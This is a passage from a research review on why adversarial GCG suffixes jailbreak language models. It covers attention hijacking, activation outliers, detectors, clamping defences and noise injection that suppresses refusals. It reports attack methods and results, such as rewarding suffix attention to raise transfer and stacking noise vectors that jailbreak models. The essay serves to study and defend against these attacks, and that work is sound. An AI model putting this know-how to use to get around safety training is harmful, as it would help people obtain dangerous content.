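Attackers have also used sinks in backdoors, where they train a model to respond to a hidden trigger. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a backdoor attack whose triggers worked at the start of the prompt, where they coincided with the existing sinks, but failed in the middle or at the end. GCG suffixes come at the end, so they would have to create their own sinks. The survey also describes a defence that compares how much each attention head attends to sinks on harmful examples and on refusals during fine-tuning, and penalises heads that attend to them more on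 the harmful examples. Both results suggest that sinks can matter for safety, but neither involves a suffix, and the survey's results don't concern the size of activations.

### How much of the attention output comes from the suffix?

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's influence at the last template token before the reply. Let $y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes to that position's attention output in one layer, summed over the heads, and let $y$ be the total from all tokens. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

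$$D_T=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}y_i\right)\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

The score of a group of tokens is its share of the total output, measured along the direction of that output. Suppose the total is (10, 0), of which the suffix contributes (9, 5) and everything else contributes (1, −5). The suffix's score is then 0.9 and the rest's is 0.1. The scores of all tokens add up to 1, but one group's score can exceed 1 if another group's is negative.

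The comparison used 30 harmful requests and the six types of suffix described earlier, from random words to handwritten jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. The suffixes all had roughly 20 tokens, so length doesn't explain the results. Averaged over the upper half of the layers in Gemma2-2B-it, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other type, including the handwritten jailbreaks. In one example of what Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking, a GCG suffix dominated the output after layer 15, while the request's contribution had begun to fade after layer 7.

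The score measures a share of what attention adds at one position, not the norm of the residual stream, so this is not evidence that GCG suffixes have activations 1.5 times as large. If every contribution in the example doubled, all the scores would stay the same. A suffix can score high because it attracts more attention, because the vectors it contributes point the same way, or because the request contributes less, and none of these requires a large activation on the suffix tokens.

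Attention seems to be the main factor. Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced the dominance score with a simple measure of the highest attention weights from the suffix to the last template token. The effect also probably doesn't come from nonsense in general, because random characters and words are as unreadable as GCG's output but did not dominate the template in the same way.

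Suffixes that hijacked the model more strongly also tended to be more effective. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the average dominance of each of 350 GCG suffixes with the share of harmful instructions on which it worked. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in layer 20, and similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 0.62 in layer 21. The relationship held when they considered only prompts that the model refused, so it can't simply be a side effect of the model preparing to comply.

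They then changed the GCG objective to reward attention from the suffix to the template tokens. Each suffix was still optimised for a single request, but worked on more of the other requests:

| Model | Average success, ordinary GCG | Average success, attention rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

Finally, they suppressed the mechanism while the model was running. They ranked all the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, across every layer and head, by attention weight and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that 60% had originally succeeded. The success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama-3.1. The paper describes this as a 2.5- to 10-fold reduction, but these rates correspond to 2.5- to 6.4-fold.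 General performance on two standard benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points.

The suppression experiment is good evidence that the attack depends on a small number of strong attention links. A disturbance spread evenly over the whole suffix fits the result less well, because 99% of the contributions were unchanged. However, the 1% with the highest weights may carry a much larger share of the total. The experiment also doesn't show whether the links carry a precisely targeted signal, since a noisy signal would also fail if it couldn't reach the template.

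### When the nonsense comes before the request

A GCG string can also work without this pattern of attention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the optimised tokens placed before the request instead of after it. They used 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives attack success when the string stayed in the position for which they had optimised it:

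| Model | String before the request | String after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Placing the optimised string before the request was not consistently better or worse than placing it after. Eddoubi and colleagues then compared how much the reply's opening tokens attended to the string and to the request. In successful attacks on Llama-2, a string placed after the request received more attention in the later layers, which agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' findings. Attacks with the string before the request also succeeded, although the request received more attention in most layers and the string received more only in the early ones. The other models showed the same trend.

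Token order is a likely explanation. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the request that precedes it. It can only draw later tokens' attention away from the request. A string placed before the request can change the request's activations, and later layers may then pick up the string's effect by attending to the request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure contributions at the last template token, while Eddoubi and colleagues average attention weights from the opening of the reply. The second measure might therefore miss a large influence on the template from a string placed first. But if Eddoubi and colleagues' result holds at the template too, GCG strings dominate the later layers when they come last, but not every GCG attack needs that dominance to work. A study of norms would then also have to measure the request's tokens, because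 a string placed first could enlarge their activations while its own stay ordinary.

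## Are their activations further from the ordinary than those of fluent jailbreaks?

A suffix's activations could be far from those of ordinary text even if their norms are ordinary. We know of no study that compares this distance for gibberish and fluent jailbreaks of equal success. The closest evidence comes from an outlier detector that flagged GCG prompts more often than AutoDAN or PAIR prompts, but less often than handwritten jailbreaks. Other studies show that optimised nonsense produces different activations from similar nonsense or natural prompts, but not which activations are further from the ordinary.

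### Suffixes against similar nonsense

*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, compared jailbreaks found with gradients to controls with very similar meanings. It found that the jailbreaks were highly out-of-distribution for the model, even relative to these controls. Unsupervised methods, which use no labels, could also separate the jailbreaks' activations from those of the controls.

One reader of *Between the Bars* describes its method in more detail in online notes, although the reader dismisses the paper as a whole. According to these notes, the jailbreaks came from nanoGCG, a version of GCG, and the baseline replaced each suffix token with its nearest neighbour. The evidence that suffixes are out-of-distribution was that the most likely next token had a much lower probability for GCG suffixes than for the baselines.

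Low confidence is a common sign that an input is unfamiliar. If the most likely token has a probability of only 0.1, the model is spreading its probability over at least ten tokens. But confidence measures the output, not the distance between activations. Not all optimised nonsense lowers it, either, since Cherepanova and Zou's optimised prompts made the target reply very predictable.

The baseline is still a useful control because it probably shares much of the suffix's odd vocabulary. According to the notes, glitch tokens appear often in the jailbreaks. These tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space, so the nearest neighbour of one may well be another. If so, rare tokens alone can't explain the difference between the two groups.

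The unsupervised method was k-means with two clusters. It places two centres among the activations, assigns each activation to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The clusters mostly separated jailbreaks from baselines, so this difference must be one of the larger sources of variation in the data.

The clusters don't show which group is further from ordinary prompts. Suppose that along some direction ordinary prompts lie at 0, jailbreaks at 5 and baselines at 10. K-means would separate the jailbreaks from the baselines perfectly, yet the jailbreaks would be closer to ordinary prompts.

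In a steering experiment also described in the notes, the researchers averaged the activations at the last suffix token for each group and subtracted the baseline average from the jailbreak average. Adding this difference to plain harmful requests led the model to give harmful answers, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The intervention worked best in the middle layers. Undirected noise would mostly cancel in the averages, so the suffixes must share a useful direction. A second version of the *Between the Bars* abstract adds that the attacks resemble their outputs in meaning. The suffixes may therefore be very unusual inputs for the model and still have a fairly specific effect on it.

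### Different internal units

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) studied whether a model processes optimised nonsense with the same internal units as natural language. It compared three kinds of prompt for retrieving facts, such as the continent a place belongs to: prompts written by humans, five-token strings from AutoPrompt, the older search method mentioned earlier, and sequences of five optimised vectors that need not correspond to real tokens.

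OPT-1.3b, the larger of two models, gave the right answer 46.1% of the time with the token strings and 28.8% of the time with the human prompts. The token strings had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts. The models also gave slightly more confident answers after the token strings, although the ranges overlapped widely.

Kervadec and colleagues measured how much two prompts activated the same intermediate units in each feed-forward block, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. A linear classifier could tell any two types apart from the activation patterns at any layer of either model.

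Prompts of different types can produce the same answer without activating the same units. On OPT-1.3b, human prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.61 among token strings, but only 0.13 when one prompt was human and the other was a token string.

Kervadec and colleagues then looked for units that one type of prompt activated often and the others rarely, and that strongly influenced the output. The smaller model, OPT-350m, had 14 such units for human prompts and four for token strings. The units for human prompts responded mostly to well-formed English words, and those for token strings often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". In OPT-1.3b, the units for token strings responded to words that were more ordinary, and the overlap between prompt types tended to be higher, so the prompt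 types may differ less in larger models.

Some of the units responded to machine-generated prompts across many different tasks. This doesn't fit undirected noise, which should activate different units each time. But the study didn't include random strings for comparison, so the units may respond to any nonsense, even if it doesn't work as a prompt. Neither model was a safety-trained chat model, so the results can't link the units to refusal. The study is relevant to GCG mainly because Cherepanova and Zou found that AutoPrompt and GCG prompts produce activations in the same cluster.

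### GCG has its own cluster, but so do fluent jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. For each request, they subtracted the activation without the jailbreak from the activation with it, both measured at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot these shifts along the directions of greatest variation.

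Their main GCG attack optimised a separate suffix for each request. It succeeded on about 86% of requests to two Vicuna models and 59% of those to Qwen1.5-14B. It succeeded on only 13% of requests to MPT-7B, so they left GCG out of that model's plot.

The shifts from each type of jailbreak formed a cluster. GCG's cluster surprised Ball and colleagues because its suffixes were all different and had no readable meaning, while the other types mostly reused a fixed wording. In the Vicuna models, jailbreaks that assign the model an evil persona lay near one another, as did those that dictate the style of the answer. Since every type formed a distinct cluster, having one doesn't make GCG unusual.

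The plot also can't show whether GCG's shifts are noisy. Vicuna-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random shift of length 20 would typically move an activation only about 0.3 along either axis of the plot. If GCG's shifts were random and the fluent jailbreaks were several units apart on the plot, GCG's shifts would look like a tight cluster even though they pointed in unrelated directions in the full space.

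The published version of the study, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), provides better evidence. It averaged the shifts for each jailbreak type and compared the directions of the averages. All the similarities were positive, and their mean ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across models, far above the roughly 1/64 typical of random directions. The jailbreak averages were much less similar to two controls, an ineffective jailbreak that translates requests into Italian and a vector that represents happiness.

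GCG suffixes therefore shift activations partly in the same direction as fluent jailbreaks. They could still shift them further, because cosine similarity ignores length.

Jailbreaks can share this direction and still work in different ways. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, on 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods. The probes accurately distinguished successful from unsuccessful attempts for methods they had been trained on, but did poorly on new ones. If success depended only on how unusual the activations were overall, the probes should have transferred better. The paper concludes that different methods work through different nonlinear features of the prompt.

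### Outside the region of harmful requests

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* measured distance more directly, with 32,507 prompts for Vicuna-7B. They include 20,000 benign instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven attacks:

| Attack | Prompts | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 340 | Gibberish suffix |
| GCG, one shared suffix | 312 | Gibberish suffix |
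| AdvPrompter | 1,872 | Readable suffix written by a trained model |
| COLD-Suffix | 436 | Suffix from a search that favours fluency |
| AutoDAN | 520 | Long role-play prompt |
| PAIR | 110 | Prompt rewritten by another model |
| ArtPrompt | 361 | Words drawn with keyboard characters |

Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside the ball that holds 80% of the harmful requests' activations. The paper takes this as evidence that jailbreaks leave the closed region it proposes, whose edge it calls the "safety boundary".

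An activation outside this ball may still be within the range of ordinary text, since activations from benign instructions might fall outside it too. In the paper's results, jailbreaks move closer to benign activations in the middle layers but stay outside the boundary. A jailbreak could therefore leave the ball because the model processes it more like a harmless request. To interpret the 40% figure, we would need to know what share of the 20,000 benign activations fell inside the ball.

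The distance involved may also be small. In 4,096 dimensions, if all coordinates vary independently and equally, nearly all activations lie at about the same distance from the centre. The radius that covers 80% of them is only about 1% larger than the average distance. If another group had the same centre but its coordinates varied 2% more, only about 17% of it would fall within that radius. The effect would be weaker for real activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. But the inclusion ratio still doesn't measure how far outside the jailbreaks are.

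Some of these attacks may also have failed. The paper describes the jailbreaks in its plots as successful, but its later refusal rates for the undefended model match whole numbers of prompts in this dataset. The rate for AdvPrompter, 82.05%, matches 1,536 of 1,872 prompts, and the rate for individual GCG, 5.29%, matches 18 of 340. For the six attacks with published rates, these counts add up to 2,132 refusals among 3,590 prompts, or 59%. If the inclusion ratio covers all these prompts, the model refused many that had left the ball.

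The paper gives the same upper limit of 40% for various types of jailbreak, so we can't tell from this result whether GCG's activations are further from the ordinary than those of fluent jailbreaks. In one of its two-dimensional plots, about half of the jailbreaks lie among the harmful requests.

### Pulling in outlying coordinates

If unusual activations cause the jailbreak, making them less unusual should restore refusal. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* tested this with a clamp that replaces a coordinate $x$ of the activation with

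$$x'=\mu+\alpha\tanh\bigl(\beta(x-\mu)\bigr).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average coordinate value in that layer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength. The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so no clamped coordinate can be further than $\alpha$ from the average. An automated search chose the layers to clamp, the strength in each layer and the fraction of coordinates affected. It rewarded refusals and penalised clamping many layers. For Vicuna-7B, it chose mainly early and middle layers, including layers 5 and 12.

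The paper reports these refusal rates on the full AdvBench benchmark of harmful requests. The last column gives the fall in the share of prompts not refused, relative to its original value:

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Refused without clamp | Refused with clamp | Relative fall in prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.73% | 99.81% | 94% |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 5.29% | 98.23% | 98% |
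| GCG, one shared suffix | 87.50% | 99.68% | 97% |
| COLD-Suffix | 59.86% | 98.02% | 95% |
| PAIR | 28.18% | 91.51% | 88% |
| AdvPrompter | 82.05% | 97.65% | 87% |
| AutoDAN | 2.50% | 20.77% | 19% |

The clamp did not make the model refuse everything. On a separate set of ordinary instructions, the average quality score was 3.28 out of 5 without the clamp and 3.33 with it. The refusal rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which has the problems described earlier.

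The clamp stopped most of PAIR's prompts even though they are fluent, so the contrast between GCG and AutoDAN does not show that gibberish depends more on outlying coordinates than fluent text does. AutoDAN is the exception among the fluent attacks, perhaps because its long role-play prompts work differently.

The tuning also favoured GCG. The search tuned the clamp on 400 requests with a shared GCG suffix, and the final test included those requests among its 520. Tuning the clamp on AutoDAN might have changed how the attacks ranked. But the GCG attack used for tuning was probably weak, because the listed settings give the shared suffix only one optimisation step. That makes the clamp's success against PAIR more impressive, since the search included no attacks like PAIR.

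GCG may also be easy to stop for reasons unrelated to its activations. In a smaller test on 50 requests, the same paper compared the clamp with two defences that only change the text. One paraphrases the prompt, and the other splits its tokens into smaller pieces. These are the refusal rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 30% | 6% | 10% |
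| Paraphrase | 86% | 62% | 26% | 2% |
| Split tokens | 62% | 30% | 36% | 0% |
| Clamp | 100% | 76% | 44% | 58% |

GCG had the highest refusal rate under all three defences. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN ranked in the same order under paraphrasing as under the clamp, even though paraphrasing doesn't clamp any coordinates. GCG suffixes depend on their exact tokens, so almost any change may break them. The clamp did much better than rewriting on DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional scenes. The clamp therefore has some effect that rewriting doesn't, and that effect extends to fluent jailbreaks.

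The results on other models are similar. On Vicuna-13B, clamping raised refusals from 38% to 100% for GCG and from 14% to 74% for AutoDAN. On Qwen-1.5-0.5B, it raised them from 7% to 90% for GCG and from 14% to 36% for AutoDAN. The gap between the attacks therefore varies a lot between models.

It is also unclear whether the clamp acts only on outliers. The search started from $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, which shrink a deviation from the average of 0.1 to 0.05, one of 4 to about 0.96, and one of 40 to 1. Large deviations shrink the most, but small ones are halved too. The tuned values may be gentler, but the clamp leaves small deviations nearly unchanged only if $\alpha\beta$ is close to 1. To show that the outliers matter, the experiment would need a control that changes ordinary coordinates by the same total amount.

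After clamping, every jailbreak activation fell inside the ball of harmful requests. The paper presents this as confirmation that the clamp returns jailbreaks to the safe region. But squeezing all activations towards the centre could also put those of benign prompts inside the ball, so the result doesn't show that the jailbreaks came to resemble refused requests.

### What an outlier detector flags

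*Revisiting JBShield* compares gibberish and fluent jailbreaks more directly. Its detector, built without any jailbreak examples, detects unusual activations in Llama-3-8B. For each prompt, it measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to those of 100 harmless prompts, and separately to those of 100 harmful ones. The smaller distance is the prompt's score, so a prompt scores high only if it resembles neither group.

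The paper's best-known result is an AUROC of 0.9946, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. The median score was 7.1 for the jailbreaks and 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts. With a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, the detector caught all 164 jailbreaks. But these jailbreaks came from the researchers' own variant of GCG, and those from plain GCG were harder to detect.

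The researchers also tested nine existing attacks with 50 prompts each, using the same 5% threshold. They compared the results with JBShield, an older detector that learns from 30 examples of each attack:

| Attack | Kind of text | Outlier detector | JBShield, trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gibberish suffix | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Long role-play prompt | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | Prompt rewritten by another model | 58% | 77% |
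| IJP | Jailbreaks collected from users | 96% | 91% |
| SAA | Handwritten template with an optimised suffix | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | Request split into fragments | 100% | 97% |
| Puzzler | Request replaced by indirect clues | 100% | 99% |
| Zulu | Request translated into Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Base64 | Request in an encoded alphabet | 100% | 97% |

GCG prompts produced unusual activations more often than PAIR prompts did, by 30 percentage points, which is too large a difference to plausibly be chance with 50 prompts each. The 16-point difference between GCG and AutoDAN is less certain. Both comparisons fit the idea that gibberish produces more unusual activations than fluent text.

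The rest of the table doesn't fit it nearly as well. The detector flagged six attacks more often than GCG, including some that use readable text. It flagged 96% of the jailbreaks that people had written and shared, and every request in Zulu, an ordinary language that looks unlike the English prompts in the reference groups. An unfamiliar format or language can evidently make activations at least as unusual as a gibberish suffix does. Even PAIR, the least unusual attack, was over the threshold in 58% of cases, compared with a target of 5% for ordinary prompts.

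JBShield detected AutoDAN about as well as GCG once it had examples of both. AutoDAN's activations are therefore just as recognisable as GCG's, even though they are closer to those of ordinary prompts, at least along the refusal direction.

The detector uses only the activations' cosine similarity to that direction. A suffix could move activations far at right angles to it, and the score would reflect only the resulting change in cosine similarity. The results therefore show that GCG often leaves an unusual pattern of refusal signals, but not whether the whole activation is unusually far from those of ordinary text.

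Even this pattern is not necessarily extreme. The researchers' GCG variant had values near zero on average, between the positive values of harmless prompts and the negative values of harmful ones. The detector flagged these prompts because few ordinary prompts lie in that gap, as with the activation between prose and computer code in the earlier example. A suffix can therefore make a harmful request a clear outlier by moving it only part of the way towards the harmless ones. According to earlier work cited by *Revisiting JBShield*, jailbreaks can succeed even when detectors of this kind classify their activations as ordinary.

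## Does random noise make a model stop refusing?

Random noise sometimes makes a model stop refusing, at least in small open-weight models. Researchers can test this without a suffix by adding noise directly to the activations and counting how many harmful requests the model then answers. The implications for suffixes are less clear, because a suffix may not produce noise of the same size or kind.

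### Moving an activation in a random direction

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* describes a simple version of the experiment on Vicuna-7B. It takes a harmful request's activation $a_l$ in layer $l$ and moves it a distance $r$ in a random direction $\hat{u}$, a vector of length 1:

$$a_l \leftarrow a_l + r\,\hat{u}.$$

At $r=0$, the model refuses more than 99% of the requests. The refusal rate falls as $r$ grows, mostly within a fairly narrow range, such as 10 to 20 on layer 0. In deeper layers, the steepest fall comes at larger distances. The paper concludes that the closed region it proposes for recognised harmful requests expands with depth.

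The starting refusal rate is a little higher than in the paper's other tests, where the same model refused 88 to 97% of plain harmful requests. The experiment probably used only requests that the model already refused.

The paper shows the model's replies to one request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, with the noise added at layer 1. At a distance of 5, the model refuses. At 30, it agrees and introduces the script. At 80, it refuses again, in a fragment that begins with a comma. At 100, it introduces the slide presentation mentioned earlier. The paper scores the replies at 5 and 80 as refusals and those at 30 and 100 as compliance.

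That sequence is hard to reconcile with a ball-shaped region. A straight line that leaves a ball never re-enters it, so a model that complies at 30 should also comply at 80. Each distance may have been tested in its own random direction, which would explain the sequence. Otherwise, the region must have an irregular shape, or refusal must depend on something other than the region.

A bigger problem is that the refusal rates come from a search for set phrases. Noise strong enough to break the model's language would therefore produce the same falling curve as noise that removes only its refusals. The printed replies suggest that both happen, since the text is still readable at 30 but odd by 80. So we can't tell from the curve how many of the lost refusals became usable harmful answers.

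### Could a suffix cause so large a shift?

A distance of 10 to 20 is hard to interpret without the length of the activation, which the paper doesn't report. The nearest published figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that first-token activations in Llama-2-7B, a related model, have a norm of about 3.5 early in the second layer. If Vicuna's activations are similar there, the noise is three to six times as long as the activation. After normalisation, the original signal would keep between a third and a sixth of its strength.

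A suffix could hardly cause a shift of 10 so early in the model. The reply begins after a template token whose starting vector is the same whatever the user writes, so a suffix cannot change that vector at the input to the first layer. After one layer, attention could have added information from the suffix only once. Two vectors of length 3.5 can be at most 7 apart, so a shift of 10 would also require an unusually long activation.

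Larger shifts are more plausible in deeper layers, because the residual stream has a larger norm there. The larger norm is another possible explanation for why the necessary distance increases with depth. If the norm is five times as large in one layer as in another, the same noise is a fifth as large relative to it. The necessary distance could then increase even if the proposed region stayed the same size relative to the activations.

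### Noise scaled to the activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, avoided this problem by scaling the noise to between 0.25 and 2 times the layer's average activation norm. They drew a random direction and added the same vector at every token of the prompt and reply, except special tokens. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families. Without noise, none of the models complied with any of the 100 harmful requests.

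They also scored the replies more strictly. A language model labeled each reply harmful or safe, and incoherent or repetitive text always counted as safe. When people checked the labels, 94% of the replies labeled harmful were in fact harmful.

Korznikov and colleagues first tested noise in 1,000 random directions on a single request for a bomb-making tutorial. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 18% of cases when the noise was twice as long as the average activation. Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3%, with noise 0.75 times the average length, and fell with more noise because the replies stopped making sense.

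They then used weaker noise on all 100 requests, again with 1,000 random directions in the middle layer. At 0.75 times the average norm, Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases, while its accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen2.5-7B complied in 3.8% of cases at half the average norm. Llama's rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception, but 0.1% each for sexual content and economic harm.

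Noise can therefore stop some refusals without doing much damage to the model's knowledge. This supports the noise-flooding hypothesis, which otherwise doesn't easily explain why a jailbroken model still gives sensible answers. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the noise interferes with how early and middle layers build up the refusal. Noise they added to late layers had much less effect, even though they scaled it to the longer activations there. Chance movement along the refusal direction is an unlikely explanation. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of 0.75 times the activation's length typically changes the component along any one direction by only 1.2% of that length, while the refusal component in the earlier example was 10%.

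A suffix could plausibly shift an activation by 0.75 times the activation's length, which is a turn of about 44 degrees if the length stays the same. A shift of twice the length would reverse the activation completely, so we probably can't learn much about suffixes from the 18% result. But even the smaller noise changes the activations of the request itself, which a suffix cannot do because it comes after the request.

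### Does the direction of the noise matter?

Korznikov and colleagues also replaced the random vectors with directions from a sparse autoencoder, which represent recognisable concepts such as "brand identity". At the same layer and vector length, these directions raised compliance with the bomb-making request by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. Across all 100 requests, compliance averaged 4.6%, the same as for random vectors, although the two tests used different layers.

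Some directions stopped far more refusals than others. Of 1,000 concept directions, 817 stopped at least one refusal and 183 stopped none. If every direction had the average 4.6% chance on each request, fewer than 10 would have failed on all 100. A direction related to modal verbs stopped refusals on 35 requests. The vectors all had the same length, so length cannot explain these differences.

The harmful directions had a cosine similarity close to zero with a known refusal direction, so they did not simply point against refusal. A direction that worked on one request often failed on others. Its success seems to depend on how it interacts with the request, which makes it hard to predict.

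Korznikov and colleagues also collected 20 random vectors that had each jailbroken the same request, and combined them into one vector that significantly raised compliance on new requests. Selecting the vectors that worked made the combined vector a targeted attack rather than random noise. Independent noise mostly cancels when combined, so the 20 vectors probably shared a useful component that was too small to notice in any one of them.

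### Fresh noise in every layer

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) used noise that was closer to an undirected disturbance. They added independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate in all layers and redrew it each time the model ran, so it had no consistent direction across tokens or layers. The harmful instructions came from Arditi and colleagues' dataset, and Llama Guard 2 classified the replies.

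For each model, they chose a range of noise levels that changed the results but left the text readable. The table gives the highest average rate of harmful replies within that range, over 12 runs. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate.

| Model | Harmful replies without noise | Highest rate with noise | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
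| Gemma-2B | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-7B | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

Models differ in the size of their activations, and the same noise has a larger effect when activations are small. So although the noise levels differ by a factor of about 300, this doesn't mean that Gemma-2-27B is 300 times as robust as Qwen2.

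On Llama-3.1-8B the rate rose from 1.8% at a noise level of 0.007 to 8.8% at 0.008 and 31.3% at 0.0095, so about a third more noise produced 17 times as many harmful replies. We would expect a sudden rise like this if the model filters out interference up to a threshold. Lower-quality text could also cause it, since Llama Guard 2 may classify incoherent replies as harmful. Shahani and Scheutz acknowledge this risk and say they limited it by choosing the noise range carefully and checking replies by hand.

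On Qwen2, the rate fell from 26% to 19% when the noise rose slightly above the level in the table. Qwen2.5-7B went from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty replies, with no harmful replies in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning had embedded refusal more deeply in this model. But Korznikov and colleagues obtained harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B using one fixed random direction in the middle layer. The model's resistance may therefore depend on the kind of noise as well as its training.

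### What noise does to the answers

If noise removed refusal and left everything else intact, the harmful answers should be about as good as the model's ordinary ones. Shahani and Scheutz didn't grade the harmful answers for accuracy, but they did test a related model on competition mathematics. This was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They gave it 15 problems and averaged the results over five runs:

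| Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct answers out of 15, reasoning model | Harmful replies, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0% |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 8.8% |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 21.6% |

They stress that the reasoning kept its general structure and that most of the damage was to arithmetic and substitution. But at a noise level of 0.007, the reasoning model had lost more than half its correct answers, while the ordinary chat model still refused nearly everything. Once the noise was strong enough that refusals were clearly failing, about two thirds or more of the correct answers were gone.

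The comparison is rough because the two models had different training, there were few problems, and noise has many more chances to cause an error in a long calculation than in a short refusal. It still casts doubt on the idea that noise always disrupts refusal before anything else. A judge may also count fluent harmful instructions as a success even if the noise has introduced mistakes.

### Random characters in the prompt

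Noise in the text is a fairer comparison with a suffix, because both enter the model as tokens and pass through the same layers. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested random changes to 450 harmful requests on 17 models in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They inserted a string of random characters before, inside or after the request, or changed, inserted or deleted single characters throughout it. Each change affected about 5% of the request's length, and each request got 25 independent attempts.

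Changing single characters raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on nearly all models. Inserting strings raised it by less, in some cases by under half as much. The table shows some of the gains. Requests to the two Llama models came with a system prompt that encouraged safe behaviour.

| Model | Success, unchanged request | Gain from random suffix | Gain from random edits | Gain from deletions |
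|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.2% | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1% | 3.3 points | 8.2 points | 10.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 3.8 points | 5.3 points | 9.3 points |

Random suffixes produced the smallest gains here, and even those may be overstated. Vega and colleagues checked a sample of the results by hand. When none of the 25 replies to a request with random suffixes complied, the automatic judge still reported a success 12.5% of the time. For unchanged requests, which had only one reply, the error rate was 2.4%. This difference alone could produce gains of three or four points. The evidence for random edits is stronger because at least three of the 25 replies had to count as compliant, which reduced the false success rate to 4.9%.

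The number of attempts matters too. If the 3.3-point gain on Llama-3-8B is genuine, random suffixes worked at least once on about 3.6% of the requests that the model had refused. If one suffix in 25 worked on each of those requests, a single random suffix worked only about 0.15% of the time. The unchanged requests had one attempt each, with the model always generating its most likely next token. When Vega and colleagues sampled tokens at random and gave unchanged requests 25 attempts as well, random changes to the text tended to lower the success rate. Deletions were an exception on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

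These suffixes were also very short, about five characters for a 100-character request, whereas a GCG suffix usually has 20 tokens. The small gains therefore don't rule out a larger effect from longer nonsense. Vega and colleagues tried longer random suffixes on a version of Zephyr-7B that its developers had trained to resist GCG. The model refused more often as the suffixes grew, and it began to refuse harmless questions too. It had apparently learned to treat an unreadable suffix as a reason to refuse.

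Character changes may work better because they alter how the tokenizer splits the request itself. Vega and colleagues suggest that the altered request keeps its meaning but no longer resembles the requests in the model's safety training. This explanation doesn't apply to GCG, because adding a suffix leaves the request's words intact.

The same study also rounded the models' weights to 4-bit precision. This change is deterministic, but like random noise, it isn't designed to affect refusal. It made Llama 3 less safe by an average of 10.5 percentage points and barely affected Llama 2. Qwen 2 7B appeared to become safer, but possibly only because its replies got worse.

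### Do suffixes succeed for the same reason?

Some kinds of noise clearly weaken refusal in these models, but that doesn't mean optimised suffixes succeed because they are noisy. The suffixes could instead work through a more specific mechanism.

Comparing success rates can't show whether random noise is as effective as a GCG search. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the random vectors and Bosco and Srinivasan's GCG suffixes both succeeded in fewer than 7% of cases, but the studies used different requests and judges, and the researchers who injected noise could choose its size and location.

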